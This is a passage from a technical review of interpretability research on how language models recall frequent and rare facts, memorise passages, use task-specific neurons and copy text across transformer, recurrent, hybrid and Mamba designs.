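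In most of the models, raising the correct token's score to a level typical of successful answers restored the first token in most failures, but most of the full answers were still wrong. Ruscio and Thompson also found questions that a model answered correctly in one wording and incorrectly in another. Copying late MLP outputs from the successful wording into the failed one increased support for the correct token. The fact's training frequency was the same in both cases, so how well a model retrieves a fact also depends on the prompt.

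### When a relation becomes linear

Frequency may also affect the form that recall takes. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, studied whether a simple formula can stand in for a model's computation:

o ≈ Ws + b

Here s is the residual stream at the subject's position in a middle layer, and o is the final state that produces the answer. In "Miles Davis plays the", the subject is "Miles Davis" and the answer is "trumpet". The matrix W and vector b are the same for every musician. To estimate W, the researchers measure how small changes in s affect o and average the results over eight examples. If the formula works across musicians, the layers between s and o act almost like a single linear map for this relation.

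The main test, called causality, uses the map to calculate how to change the state for Miles Davis so that the model answers "guitar". The score is the share of these changes that produce the intended answer. Merullo and colleagues compared this score, for 24 relations in three models, with how often subjects and objects appeared together in training. The correlation was 0.82, versus 0.66 for the frequency of the subject alone and 0.59 for the object alone.

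Average causality exceeded 0.9 once a relation's subjects and objects had appeared together about 1,000 times in OLMo-7B, 2,000 times in GPT-J and 4,000 times in OLMo-1B. In the OLMo models, this held from early in training to the end, so how often the subjects and objects had appeared together mattered more than how long the model had trained.

The thresholds depend on the choice of 0.9 as the cut-off, so they do not necessarily mark a sudden change. They are also averages over whole relations. A model may have seen the capital of a small country only a few times but still retrieve it with the map it learned from France and Japan. The result is therefore about rare relations and doesn't show that models process rare facts within a common relation differently.

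The relation between stars and their constellations is the best candidate for being handled differently. The pairs appeared together only about 21 times on average, and causality in OLMo-7B was 44%, yet the model answered 84% of the questions correctly after five examples. Merullo and colleagues leave open whether the model recalls these facts by a nonlinear method or whether the eight examples gave a poor estimate of a linear map that does exist.

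The relationship is strong enough to estimate training frequencies from a model's internal states. A predictor trained on OLMo-7B estimated how often an object appeared in GPT-J's training data to within a factor of ten in 65% of cases. The figure was 42% for a predictor based on the model's answers and their probabilities, and 31% for guessing the average. Individual estimates can be far off. "Princess Diana" appeared 27,094 times, but the estimate was 5,826 when the subject was Prince William and 131 when it was Prince Harry.

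### Features for known and unknown names

Models also represent whether they recognise a name. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They called an entity known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and unknown if it got them all wrong. They used sparse autoencoders to find features that were active on one group and rarely on the other.

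The best features were in the middle layers and worked for all four types of entity. One feature for unknown names activates on the invented player "Wilson Brown", the misspelling "Michael Joordan" and the non-existent Beatles song "Turquoise Submarine".

The team tested the features on the chat version of Gemma 2 2B with 100 questions about unknown entities. Strengthening the unknown-name feature made the model decline almost all of them, and could also make it decline a question about a famous player. Strengthening a known-name feature reduced refusals slightly and led the model to invent an answer about Wilson Brown. These changes were about twice the size of the residual stream, so they don't show what the features do at normal strength. A version of the model that could no longer write the unknown-name direction to the residual stream declined far less often, which is better evidence.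 The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

The features also influence recall directly. The attention heads that extract attributes attend more to known names than to unknown ones. When Ferrando and colleagues strengthened the unknown-name feature, these heads attended less even to known names. A model may thus recall less about an unfamiliar name both because the heads have fewer attributes to extract and because the unknown-name feature makes them extract less.

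In 2025 Anthropic traced a related mechanism in its model Claude 3.5 Haiku by working out which features activate or suppress others. "Can't answer" features seem to be active by default whenever a user asks something, and they lead the model to decline when asked which sport the unknown Michael Batkin plays. The name "Michael Jordan" activates known-entity features, which suppress the "can't answer" features and allow the model to answer "Basketball".

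Strengthening the known-entity features on the Batkin question made the model name a seemingly random sport. Weakening them on the Jordan question sometimes produced non-answers such as "Hypothetical". But strengthening the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make the model decline the Jordan question, and most of the interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity. The traced circuit is therefore probably only part of the mechanism.

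A partly familiar name can suppress the model's default of declining to answer, even when the model doesn't know the answer. When Anthropic asked the model for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he did not write. His name had weakly activated the known-entity features, and the model declined when Anthropic suppressed those features enough. When asked about a less well-known researcher, the model declined without any intervention.

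Error rates also depend on the kind of question. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) reports that models gave wrong answers to 37% to 47% of questions about founding years, compared with under 1% for capitals. It suggests this is because any four-digit number can look plausible as a year. Capitals are also better known, which probably explains some of the difference.

These features are the clearest case so far of something specific to unfamiliar inputs. They are selective, and changing them changes the model's behaviour. But they stop the model from answering, much as the shared output direction for unseen tokens keeps those tokens out of the text. They don't help the model retrieve rare facts. Claude may not need to detect that a name is rare, because it declines by default unless it recognises the name.

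### Popular and obscure subjects compared

Few experiments directly compare how models recall facts about popular and obscure subjects. The closest is in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* by Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025). They gave 12,293 factual prompts to Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, and measured how much each wrong answer relied on the subject's name by blocking attention to the name and recording how far the model's predictions shifted. They called an error associated if the shift was larger than the average for correct answers, and unassociated otherwise.

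When a model says that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, the error is associated, because the model has learned a strong link between him and the city. An error is unassociated when the model has learned nothing about the person and its answer is a guess, such as Portland for Brenda Johnston's birthplace. The table shows the results for Llama, with popularity measured by Wikipedia page views.

| Popularity of subject | Correct | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
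|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest group | 5% | 1% | 94% |
| Highest group | 52% | 14% | 34% |

Inside the model, associated errors looked much like correct answers. In unassociated errors, the vector at the subject's position was about 5% shorter in the middle layers, and attention carried less information from it to the end of the prompt. Training Llama to decline worked on 82% of unassociated errors but only 33% of associated ones. This fits the Karpathy example, in that a familiar name sets off ordinary recall whether or not the result is true.

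Cheang and colleagues attribute unassociated errors to a different process, but their measurements fit a weaker form of ordinary recall equally well. Their definition also exaggerates the contrast, because the cut-off is the average for correct answers and many correct answers must fall below it too.

A better test would use only correct answers, comparing those about the most popular subjects with those about the least popular. If the study's three popularity groups are equal in size, the least popular group contains about 200 correct answers from Llama, enough for a first attempt.

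### Passages memorised word for word

A particular 64-token passage is much rarer than any word in it, although models mostly memorise passages that appear repeatedly in their training data. Researchers usually count a passage as memorised if the model, given its first k tokens, reproduces the next k exactly.

*Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) provides the strongest evidence that memorisation depends on identifiable parts of a model. It studied Pythia models with k set to 32. In models with up to 1 billion parameters, changing a single attention head removed memorisation. In the 1-billion-parameter model, changing the most influential 0.002% of parameters, about 20,000, also removed it completely. Changing small sets of parameters also worked in models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, without worsening the loss on other text. Most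 of these parameters were in attention layers.

*Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) reports that pruning redundant attention heads suppresses memorisation in GPT-2 XL and in Pythia models of 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. *Analyzing Memorization in Large Language Models through the Lens of Model Attribution* (2025) reports that bypassing whole attention blocks reduced memorisation while preserving reasoning ability fairly well, especially for blocks in later layers.

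However, exact reproduction is a sensitive measure, because a single wrong token counts as failure. If an intervention lowers the chance of getting each token right from 100% to 95%, the chance of getting 32 in a row is 0.95³², or about 19%. A small general disturbance could therefore stop the model from reproducing most memorised passages while barely affecting its average loss on ordinary text. Comparing the per-token loss on memorised passages with that on equally predictable ordinary text would show how selective the head is.

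The single-head result does not mean that the head stores the passages. *Guess or Recall?* (2025) describes earlier work by Huang, Yang and Potts, who found that memorised text depends on many trigger tokens in the prompt and that the model fills the gaps with its general language ability. A head that passes on information from those triggers could be necessary for reciting many different passages without containing any of them. It would resemble an induction head, which performs the same operation on any text.

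## Whether kinds of task have their own neurons

Several teams have looked for neurons that serve one kind of task, such as grammar, arithmetic or reasoning about other people, and not the others. These tasks come up constantly, unlike obscure facts and memorised passages, but if models have separate neurons for them, they might also have neurons for a rare construction such as "a beautiful five days".

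### Tracing a circuit through individual neurons

Most circuit studies treat each MLP as one unit, which hides any division of labour among its neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, traced circuits neuron by neuron in Llama 3.1 8B, which has about 459,000 neurons. Their main test was subject-verb agreement. Each prompt, such as "The secretaries near the cars", has a counterpart with a singular subject, "The secretary near the cars". The team measured the gap between the model's scores for "have" and "has", and ranked neurons by

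importance = (activation on the prompt − activation on its counterpart) × gradient

averaged over 300 pairs. The gradient estimates how much the gap changes when the neuron's activation changes slightly. Such estimates are unreliable in a deep network, where a large change can have a very different effect from a small one. The team therefore froze the attention weights, normalisation factors and gates at their values for each prompt, which makes the remaining calculation close to linear. They used this simplification only to rank neurons and tested the resulting circuits in the original model.

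To test a circuit, the team kept its neurons and set all others to their average values. If the gap is 5 in the full model and 0 with every neuron at its average, a circuit that produces a gap of 4.5 on its own is 90% faithful. The team also removed the circuit and checked that little of the gap remained. About 100 neurons were enough to control the choice of verb, and with about 200 the circuit did nearly perfectly on both tests with new sentences. These counts include a neuron twice if it is used at two token positions, so the number of distinct neurons may be lower.

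The circuit is small partly because it is made up of individual neurons. Earlier work often traced the entries of an MLP's output vector, each of which mixes contributions from every neuron in the layer, and those circuits were about 100 times larger. Importance is also very unevenly spread, so the top few neurons account for most of the effect. The task is also small, since the model only has to choose between "have" and "has". The other neurons are set to their average values and the attention heads still run, which preserves any processing that is the same for singular and plural subjects. The 100 neurons determine which verb the model chooses, but they could not process the sentence on their own.

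### Steering the answer to a two-step question

Arora and colleagues also traced 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" To answer that one, the model must get from Dallas to Texas, then to Austin. They found 257 important neurons for this question. Using automatically generated descriptions of what activates each neuron, they picked out 23 and sorted them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin".

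They then multiplied each group's activations by a chosen factor between −4 and 4. For every group except "state", five of the six, this changed the model's top answer in the expected way. Suppressing the "Texas" neurons, for example, made the model name the capitals of other states. Scaling one "say a capital" neuron in layer 23 could switch the top answer from the capital to the state for most of the 50 questions.

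That neuron handles a relation rather than a particular fact, since it has a similar effect for many states. The evidence for the groups is weaker than the evidence for the neuron, because the team chose each group's members by hand and tuned the factor separately for each.

### Four groups of neurons for four kinds of task

Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, applied a similar method to 46 tasks in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. They sorted the tasks into language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning, because neuroscientists link each to a different network in the human brain. As in the agreement study, they paired each prompt with one that had a different answer, such as "132 − 129 =" with "130 − 129 =". For each task, they kept the most important 0.1%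 of neurons, between 1,311 and 2,523 depending on the model.

Overlap is again the number of neurons that both tasks use, divided by the number that either task uses. The team also ran the model on one task while setting the neurons found for a second task to the values they would have on the first task's counterpart prompt. The table shows averages over the six models.

| Kind of task | Tasks | Overlap: same kind | Overlap: other kinds | Accuracy lost: same kind | Accuracy lost: other kinds |
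|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 8 | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Formal | 20 | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Physical | 9 | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social | 9 | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

Overall, tasks of the same kind had an overlap of 12.9% and an accuracy loss of 25.9 points, compared with 3.0% and 2.5 points for tasks of different kinds. The difference in accuracy loss was not statistically significant for social reasoning. An algorithm that grouped tasks by overlap alone largely recovered the four kinds.

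The groups are less separate than the ratios suggest. An overlap of 12.9% means that two tasks of the same kind share about 23% of their neurons, so most of each task's neurons are not shared even within a kind. An overlap of 3.0% is also far more than random selection would produce.

| Neurons kept per task | Same kind | Different kinds | Expected from random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 0.03% |
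| 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 0.05% |
| 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 0.5% |
| 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 2.6% |

At the 0.1% threshold, tasks of different kinds share about 60 times as many neurons as they would by chance. As the threshold widens to include more neurons, the difference between kinds shrinks. Specialisation is therefore concentrated in the highest-ranked neurons, and the many neurons with smaller effects are much more widely shared.

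The losses in accuracy also depend on how the neurons are ablated. Replacing a neuron's value with the one from the counterpart prompt pushes the model towards the wrong answer, while replacing it with an average value only removes information. When Han and colleagues repeated the test in Qwen2.5-32B with average values, the loss on tasks of the same kind fell from 19.6 to 6.2 points for language, from 32.9 to 8.0 for formal reasoning and from 14.9 to 1.8 for physical reasoning. Tasks of other kinds lost about 0.6 points, so the neurons are still selective, but the model can do most of each task without the information they carry.

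### Whether the groups reflect kinds of reasoning

Tasks of the same kind tend to use similar words, which alone could make their neurons overlap. To check this, Han and colleagues also grouped the tasks by the similarity of their prompts, using four measures. The best of these groupings scored 0.39, while grouping by neuron overlap scored 0.78, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match with the four kinds of task and 0 is chance. In GPT-2 Small, which can do the language tasks but fails the reasoning tasks, the three kinds of reasoning did not form separate groups.

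These controls don't rule out an effect of the answer's format. The method examines neurons at the last token before the answer, and all nine arithmetic tasks require a number, so some "formal" neurons may simply help the model choose between numbers. GPT-2 is a poor check on this, because it mostly preferred the same answer for both versions of a reasoning problem. Seven of the nine physical tasks also share one prompt template. Comparing arithmetic problems that have yes-or-no answers with other yes-or-no questions would help separate the effects of format from those of reasoning.

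The language group may be narrower than its name suggests, since five of its eight tasks test grammatical agreement. Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, studied 67 grammatical phenomena in seven models and found that different types of agreement use overlapping units, in Russian and Chinese as well as English. Hanna and colleagues found no unified region for language. Models might therefore have shared neurons for agreement but no group for language as a whole.

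Han and colleagues call the organisation modular, but they did not measure whether the neurons in each group have stronger links to one another than to the rest of the model.

### Attention heads that several tasks share

Some evidence suggests that different tasks use the same parts of a model. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) compared the circuits that GPT-2 Medium uses for two tasks. In one, the model reads that Matthew and Robert spent time together, followed by "Robert gave a ring to", and should answer "Matthew". In the other, it reads a list of three coloured objects and names the colour of one of them. The two circuits shared 25 of 32 attention heads, or 78%.

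In both tasks, some heads detect that a word has been repeated ("Robert", or the name of the object) and others copy the answer from the prompt. The tasks differ mainly in the step between, where inhibition heads steer the copying heads away from "Robert" in the name task, and a different set of heads points them towards the right object in the colour task. The model was only 49.6% accurate on colours, but accuracy rose to 93.7% when the researchers forced the inhibition heads to attend to the two wrong colours and did the same to a head that lowers the score of whatever it attends to. The copying heads responded as expected from the name circuit, so the inhibition and copying heads can work together on either task.

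The 78% figure is not typical. Merullo and colleagues chose the colour task because it seemed to need a similar strategy. A circuit for recalling capital cities shared only 4 of its 16 components with both tasks, and all four were copying heads. The two tasks also shared fewer heads in larger models. Of the ten most important heads for each task, five were the same in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL, although many of the differing heads still did the same job.

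Newer comparisons show that how much tasks share depends on the size of the units compared. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* examined six tasks in five models. When the units were attention heads and whole MLPs, the circuits identified by one method for different tasks overlapped by 56% on average. Removing a task's own circuit lowered performance on it by only 0.7 points more than removing another task's circuit did, or by 5.4 points more with a second method. When the units were neurons, removing a task's own circuit was far more damaging than removing another task's. Both results can hold because two tasks can use different neurons in the same MLP.

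The neuron circuits were also less consistent across prompts from the same task. For each prompt, the researchers extracted a circuit containing 10% of the model's neurons. Only about 4% of a typical circuit consisted of neurons that recurred in at least half of the task's prompts, compared with 78% to 89% for the larger units. This recurring core was therefore roughly 0.4% of all neurons, though removing it still hurt performance on most tasks.

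Heads can differ between tasks too. *Weight Patching* (2026) reports little overlap among the most important heads and neurons for six instruction-following tasks in Llama models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. But tasks that use different heads may still share a mechanism. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) studied models' tendency to reuse material from the prompt. Searches based on different relations found different sets of heads, but the sets contained a common component that worked across relations, much as the copying circuits for rare and common words did.

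### Selective without being reserved

A neuron can look specific to one task because of how researchers choose the prompts. Suppose a neuron responds to plural nouns, with an activation of 2.0 on "keys" and 0.5 on "key", and a gradient of 0.4. Its importance for agreement is (2.0 − 0.5) × 0.4 = 0.6. If its activation is 1.1 on both "132 − 129 =" and "130 − 129 =", its importance for subtraction is zero, even though it may be doing something useful on both prompts. Of the two circuits, only the one for agreement includes the neuron, but the neuron might also help the model choose between "this" and "these" or translate a plural noun.

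The neurons that Arora and colleagues found fit this description. One in their agreement circuit responds to plural nouns in several languages. Another activates strongly in one direction for plural English subjects and in the other for what seem to be Spanish and Portuguese forms of "to be able to". The automatic description of a third includes chemical production. The team also removed 12 neurons by hand from the circuits in their case studies because they appeared for every dataset and at many positions. Removing them makes the circuits easier to read but also makes them look more specific than they are.

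To show that neurons are reserved for agreement, researchers would have to remove them and find that the model still handles a wide range of other text almost as well. Han and colleagues' comparison of 46 tasks is a partial version of this test, and their language neurons come closest to passing it. But the comparison doesn't cover ordinary text, where the same neurons could have many other uses.

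Conversely, a component that two tasks share may function differently in each. In *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, Mohapatra and Bassett (2026) gave models a list of connections between points and asked whether a particular one was present. In Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-14B, they changed an early internal state so that the model answered about a different connection from the one in the written instruction. The same attention heads then responded to different connections and affected later heads differently. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) also notes that a head reused by different tasks often produces different outputs. Counting shared components is therefore not enough to determine whether two tasks share a computation.

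### Learning a rare construction from commoner ones

For rare constructions, the best evidence comes from changing the training data. In *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, Misra and Mahowald (2024) studied the construction in "a beautiful five days". They trained small transformers on a 100-million-word corpus in which they detected the construction 2,448 times, or in about 0.02% of utterances. They trained others on the same corpus with those examples replaced by other text.

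To score a phrase, they compared the model's probability with the one that word frequencies alone would give:

score = (1 / length) × log(P(phrase, from the model) / P(phrase, from word frequencies))

A model passed a test item if it scored the correct phrase above all four altered versions, which either swapped the adjective and number or left out a word. None of the test phrases appeared in training. Models trained on the full corpus passed 70% of the items, and those that had never seen the construction passed 47%. Misra and Mahowald put chance at 6.25%, which assumes that the four comparisons are independent. A model that ranked the five versions at random would pass 20% of the items, still well below 47%. Simple models that count sequences of two or four words passed none.

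The search for examples could have missed a few. To check whether this mattered, the researchers replaced 300 examples with a scrambled order, such as "a five beautiful days", and found that the results hardly changed. When every example was scrambled, models learned the scrambled order less well than models trained without any examples learned the real one. Models whose training data contained only the order "five beautiful a days" passed 37% of the tests on that order and 43% of the tests on the real order, which was not in their training data.

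Misra and Mahowald then removed more common constructions related to this one as well. Phrases such as "a few days" also put "a" before a plural noun, and sentences such as "five miles is a long way to go" treat a plural measure as a single unit. Models trained without constructions like these gave much lower scores to unseen examples of the original construction. Removing a large amount of unrelated text had less effect, so the loss of data alone can't explain the drop. Removing phrases such as "the beautiful five days" made almost no difference, although they look most like the original construction. Removing the related constructions also mattered much less when the training data included the original construction itself.

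Models that never saw this construction could not have formed a circuit that only it trains, so much of their ability to handle it must come from parts that other phrases trained. Direct examples add a further 23 points, which could come from adjustments to the same parts or from something more specific. The study can't distinguish these possibilities because it measured only the models' preferences. A direct test would be to trace the neurons that favour "a beautiful five days" and check whether removing them also affects "a few days". This would be most informative if done both in models trained with the construction and in models trained without it.

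## Copying and factual recall in recurrent, hybrid, looped and diffusion models

Almost all the evidence so far comes from standard transformers, whose attention heads can read from every earlier token. Other designs restrict or change that access. If a model without attention copies and recalls facts in the same steps as a transformer, those steps probably come from the task of predicting text rather than from one kind of component. If a design fails mainly on rare inputs, the failure suggests which operation those inputs depend on.

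### The limit on copying in recurrent models

A recurrent model reads text one token at a time and keeps a running summary, called its state, which stays the same size however long the text gets. It predicts the next token from this state and can't look back at earlier tokens. State-space models are a modern kind of recurrent model, and Mamba, released in 2023, is the best known.

Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, proved that a fixed-size state limits exact copying. A model whose state can take M different values can reproduce at most M different texts. A vocabulary of D tokens allows Dᴸ texts of length L, so for random text

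P(perfect copy) < M / Dᴸ

A state of 1,000 numbers with 32 bits each holds 32,000 bits, which is enough for about 2,000 random tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. The paper also constructs a two-layer transformer that can copy far longer texts. Like an induction head, it finds an earlier match and copies what came next, but it matches several tokens at once.

In practice, state-space models have trouble well before they reach this limit. Jelassi and colleagues compared Pythia transformers with Mamba models of similar size trained on the same data. The Mamba models were generally slightly better at predicting ordinary text. But at finding a phone number in a list of at least 70 names, the smallest transformer, with 410 million parameters, beat the largest Mamba, with 2.8 billion. A Mamba can do well if the search key comes before the text. When small models were trained from scratch with the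 key first, the recurrent ones handled longer texts than they had trained on, because they could ignore everything that didn't match it.

The limit should matter more for rare words, because unpredictable text takes more space to store. Under an ideal code, a token with probability p needs log₂(1/p) bits. Chung and Kim's small model had average losses equivalent to about 5.5 bits on frequent words and 14.7 bits on the rarest. At those rates, 32,000 bits could hold about 5,800 frequent words but only 2,200 of the rarest. One experiment in *Repeat After Me* fits this reasoning. Shuffling the words of natural passages, which makes them harder to compress, hurt copying in both kinds of model but hurt Mamba more. The largest Mamba could not copy any shuffled passage of 300 tokens. Shuffling changes word order but not word frequency, so this is only indirect evidence about rare words.

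### Repeated word pairs that are rare in training

An earlier study, *Zoology* (Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues, 2023), tested the effect of frequency directly by comparing attention with gated convolutions. A convolution combines earlier positions using weights that depend only on how far back each position is, and gating multiplies the result by another vector computed from the input. The researchers trained 17 models across the two types on the same data, then looked at the second token of word pairs that had already appeared in the same text but at most 1,250 times in training. In a passage that names the lyricist Tim Rice twice, for example, the second "Rice" would count if "Tim Rice" was rare enough in training.

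The table shows perplexity for models with about 360 million parameters. RWKV is usually described as a recurrent model, but the paper shows that it can also be written as a gated convolution.

| Model | Repeated rare pairs | All other tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 1.98 | 10.62 |
| RWKV | 3.82 | 10.51 |
| Hyena | 3.83 | 10.75 |
| H3 | 4.81 | 11.00 |

A perplexity of 1.98 means the model typically gave the correct token a probability of 51%, and 3.82 means 26%. On all other tokens, RWKV was slightly better than attention. Repeated rare pairs made up 6.4% of the text but accounted for 82% of the average gap between attention and the other designs. The gap was largest for the rarest pairs. An attention model with 70 million parameters did better on repeated rare pairs than a Hyena model with 1.4 billion.

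This result is the clearest sign in any architecture that copying matters more for rare inputs, but it doesn't show that copying works differently for them. A model can learn a common pair such as "of the" from training and predict it without looking back, so poor copying does little harm there. It has to copy a rare pair such as "Tim Rice" from earlier in the text. The measure also concerns rare pairs rather than rare tokens, and both words in a rare pair can be common.

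*Zoology* then tried to repair the convolutional models by adding attention in fewer than 10% of the layers, only at positions where a pair of tokens repeated. This closed more than 80% of the gap on repeated pairs. The added attention fixes most of a problem concentrated in rare pairs, even though where it acts depends on repetition and not on how rare a pair is.

Repeated rare pairs have since become a common test for recurrent models. A rare pair might also be hard to copy because its earlier occurrence is far back, so *Just read twice* (2024) compares pairs of different frequencies only when the two occurrences are at least 1,024 tokens apart. *Latest Exact Match Attention* (2026) tests only rare pairs and varies the distance between occurrences, for transformers and for Gated DeltaNet, a newer recurrent design. It also replaces the earlier occurrences with random tokens and measures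 the loss again to estimate how much each prediction depended on those occurrences. According to the paper, remembering a pair may not be enough to predict it. For example, if a text mentions "Maison Bergey" and later "Maison Blanche", copying from the latest match gives "Blanche" even when "Bergey" is right.

### What plays the part of an induction head in Mamba

A transformer copies in two steps. A previous-token head marks each position with the token before it, and an induction head then finds the mark that matches the current token. In *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025) looked for the same steps in small two-layer models trained from scratch. Their task gives a list of key-value pairs followed by one of the keys, and the model must output that key's value. For example, the answer after "A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C" is 3.

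The researchers replaced the relevant key in the list with a different one, which usually stopped the model from answering correctly. They then restored the second layer's original input at a single position. The table shows the probability of the correct answer in the largest models. Based is a design that alternates short convolutions with a form of attention that needs less computation than standard attention.

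| Condition | Attention | Based | Mamba |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original list | 100.0% | 98.5% | 90.3% |
| Key replaced | 4.8% | 7.4% | 4.9% |
| Restored at the value ("3") | 100.0% | 98.5% | 5.4% |
| Restored at the final key ("C") | 4.3% | 7.1% | 90.3% |

In the attention model, the first layer attaches the key to the value's position, as a previous-token head would, and the second layer retrieves the value. Mamba's first layer does both steps, moving the answer to the end of the list.

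Further interventions tested the steps inside that layer separately. Before updating its state, each Mamba layer applies a short convolution, which mixes every token with the three before it. In nine of the ten Mamba models that learned the task, restoring the convolution's output at the next key in the list ("F" in the example) recovered the answer. The convolution therefore combines a key and its value at one position, and the recurrent state carries the pair forward until the model uses it. Models whose convolution covered only the current token failed to learn the task.

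The choice of component also depends on the task. In a second task, a key and its value could be several tokens apart, as "John" and "chicken" are in "John had some chicken". Mamba could learn this task without the convolution, using two layers much as a transformer does. The operation evidently varies less than the components that carry it out. All pairings of key and value were equally likely in the first task, but some were more likely than others in the second, so models could sometimes guess the answer without the key. The main results don't separate common pairings from rare ones.

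### Gather and aggregate heads in large models

Bick, Xing and Gu (2025), in *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models*, found a related two-step mechanism in models with 7 to 8 billion parameters trained on ordinary text. For example, a prompt might list "institute:0" and "scallops:84" on separate lines, and then ask for the value of "scallops". A gather head condenses each line into the vector at its final token, the line break. In a later layer, an aggregate head compares these summaries and retrieves the one that matches. Mamba models have no attention heads, but their recurrent layers are also divided into units that carry information between positions. Bick and colleagues treat these units as heads.

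Llama-3.1-8B depends heavily on a few such heads. With 20 entries in the list, it answered 85.6% of questions correctly. Removing one gather head lowered this to 76%, and removing one aggregate head lowered it to 62%. The effect was larger in a version of Llama that lacked its last 14 layers and kept only one head in each of the last two remaining layers. That version scored 66% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam answered with a letter. Without either of the two heads, it scored about 25%, the same as guessing.

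The team then ranked heads by how much each mattered for looking up list entries, and removed the top 30 from complete models. Llamba is a state-space model trained to imitate Llama. Zamba2 is a hybrid of many recurrent layers and a few attention layers, and the team removed only its attention heads. The knowledge tests score whole answers, so the model doesn't have to look up a letter.

| Model | Type | MMLU: before and after | Knowledge tests: before and after |
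|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Transformer | 68.1% → 38.7% | 68.5% → 64.4% |
| Llamba-8B | State-space | 60.7% → 58.1% | 69.1% → 68.2% |
| Zamba2-7B | Hybrid | 65.1% → 54.0% | 70.6% → 67.3% |

In Llama and Zamba2, removing these heads harms retrieval from the prompt much more than recall of stored knowledge. Bick and colleagues attribute Llamba's small drops in performance to redundancy, because many weak heads do what a few strong ones do in Llama. Other results support this explanation. Heads in the state-space models spread their weight over neighbouring tokens, while those in the transformer concentrate it on the right ones. Pruned state-space models also needed two to four aggregate heads where the pruned transformer needed one.

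But Llamba is less robust than the table suggests. Removing the same 30 heads raised its perplexity on the last word of a passage by 82%, from 4.09 to 7.44, which is not far below Llama's 115% increase. Ranking heads one at a time is also unreliable when heads can replace one another, so the 30 chosen in Llamba may not have been the most important.

None of these tests shows whether the heads matter more for rare words. MMLU answers are single letters, which are very common tokens. The lists include unusual words such as "neuropsychiatry", but the team did not compare them with common words.

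### What hybrid models leave to attention

Zamba2-7B is a hybrid with six recurrent (Mamba) layers for every attention layer. Bick and colleagues chose nine attention heads that seemed important for MMLU and stopped them from bringing information to the last position of the prompt. The MMLU score fell from 64.3% to 34.9%, while scores on knowledge tasks stayed at about 70%. The model therefore needs attention for the aggregating step. The team left the recurrent layers unchanged, so those layers may also contribute to this step.

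A second experiment added attention to a model that had none. The team trained a Mamba layer to imitate each layer of Llama separately, then combined the Mamba layers into a complete model. It scored 64% on knowledge tests, close to Llama's 69%, but only 33% on MMLU, compared with Llama's 67%. Restoring one original Llama layer usually made little difference to the MMLU score or lowered it, except for layer 17, which raised it to 50%. Restoring just two of that layer's attention heads had the same effect. *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids* (2026) builds on this result by using head ablations to decide where a hybrid should keep attention.

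Recurrent layers seem to add little when attention can copy the answer from earlier in the text. *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level* (Li and Merrill, 2026) measured the loss of two closely matched 7-billion-parameter models, Olmo 3 and Olmo Hybrid, on every token of the same natural texts. The hybrid had lower loss overall, but its advantage almost disappeared on the last token of long repeated phrases. This could be a floor effect, since both models should be nearly certain by the end of a long repeat. However, the hybrid's relative advantage was smaller on repeats even after Li and Merrill controlled for each token's difficulty.

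The hybrid gained more on content words, such as nouns and verbs, than on function words. Its average advantages were 0.038 and 0.024 nats, which correspond to probabilities about 3.9% and 2.4% higher than the transformer's. Content words are usually rarer, but the difference remained after Li and Merrill controlled for token frequency, so frequency can't fully explain it. They made no changes inside either model, so the comparison doesn't show which components produce the advantage.

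### How Mamba recalls facts

Mamba blocks have no separate MLPs, which are where transformers most likely store facts. In each block, one path carries information between tokens through the convolution and the state, and a second path, the gate, processes each token separately. The block multiplies the outputs of the two paths and passes the product through an output matrix to the residual stream.

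*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* applied causal tracing to Mamba-2.8B on 400 facts. For example, the researchers replaced "Michael Jordan" with "Pelé" in a prompt about his sport, then restored one internal state at a time. As in transformers, the states that mattered most were at the last token of the name in the early and middle layers, and at the end of the prompt in later layers. In Mamba, this shift came at around layer 46. Blocking information from the name also impaired recall in layers 43 to 48, where the model seems to pass the recalled attribute to later tokens.

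The roles of the individual components were less clear. The output of the recurrent state had large effects only at the end of the prompt, like attention in a transformer. No component matched transformer MLPs, which have strong effects only at the name. The gate came closest, but its effects were weak. The output matrix mattered both at the name and at the end of the prompt. It was also the best place to edit facts with ROME, although, as in transformers, a successful edit is only weak evidence of where the model stored the fact.

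Mamba also recalled facts in a similar way to a Pythia model of the same size. A linear map from the subject's vector to the answer worked for more than half the facts in 10 of 26 relations in Mamba and 11 in Pythia. In both models, the map did poorly for relations with many possible answers. The researchers used facts that the model already knew and did not separate well-known subjects from obscure ones.

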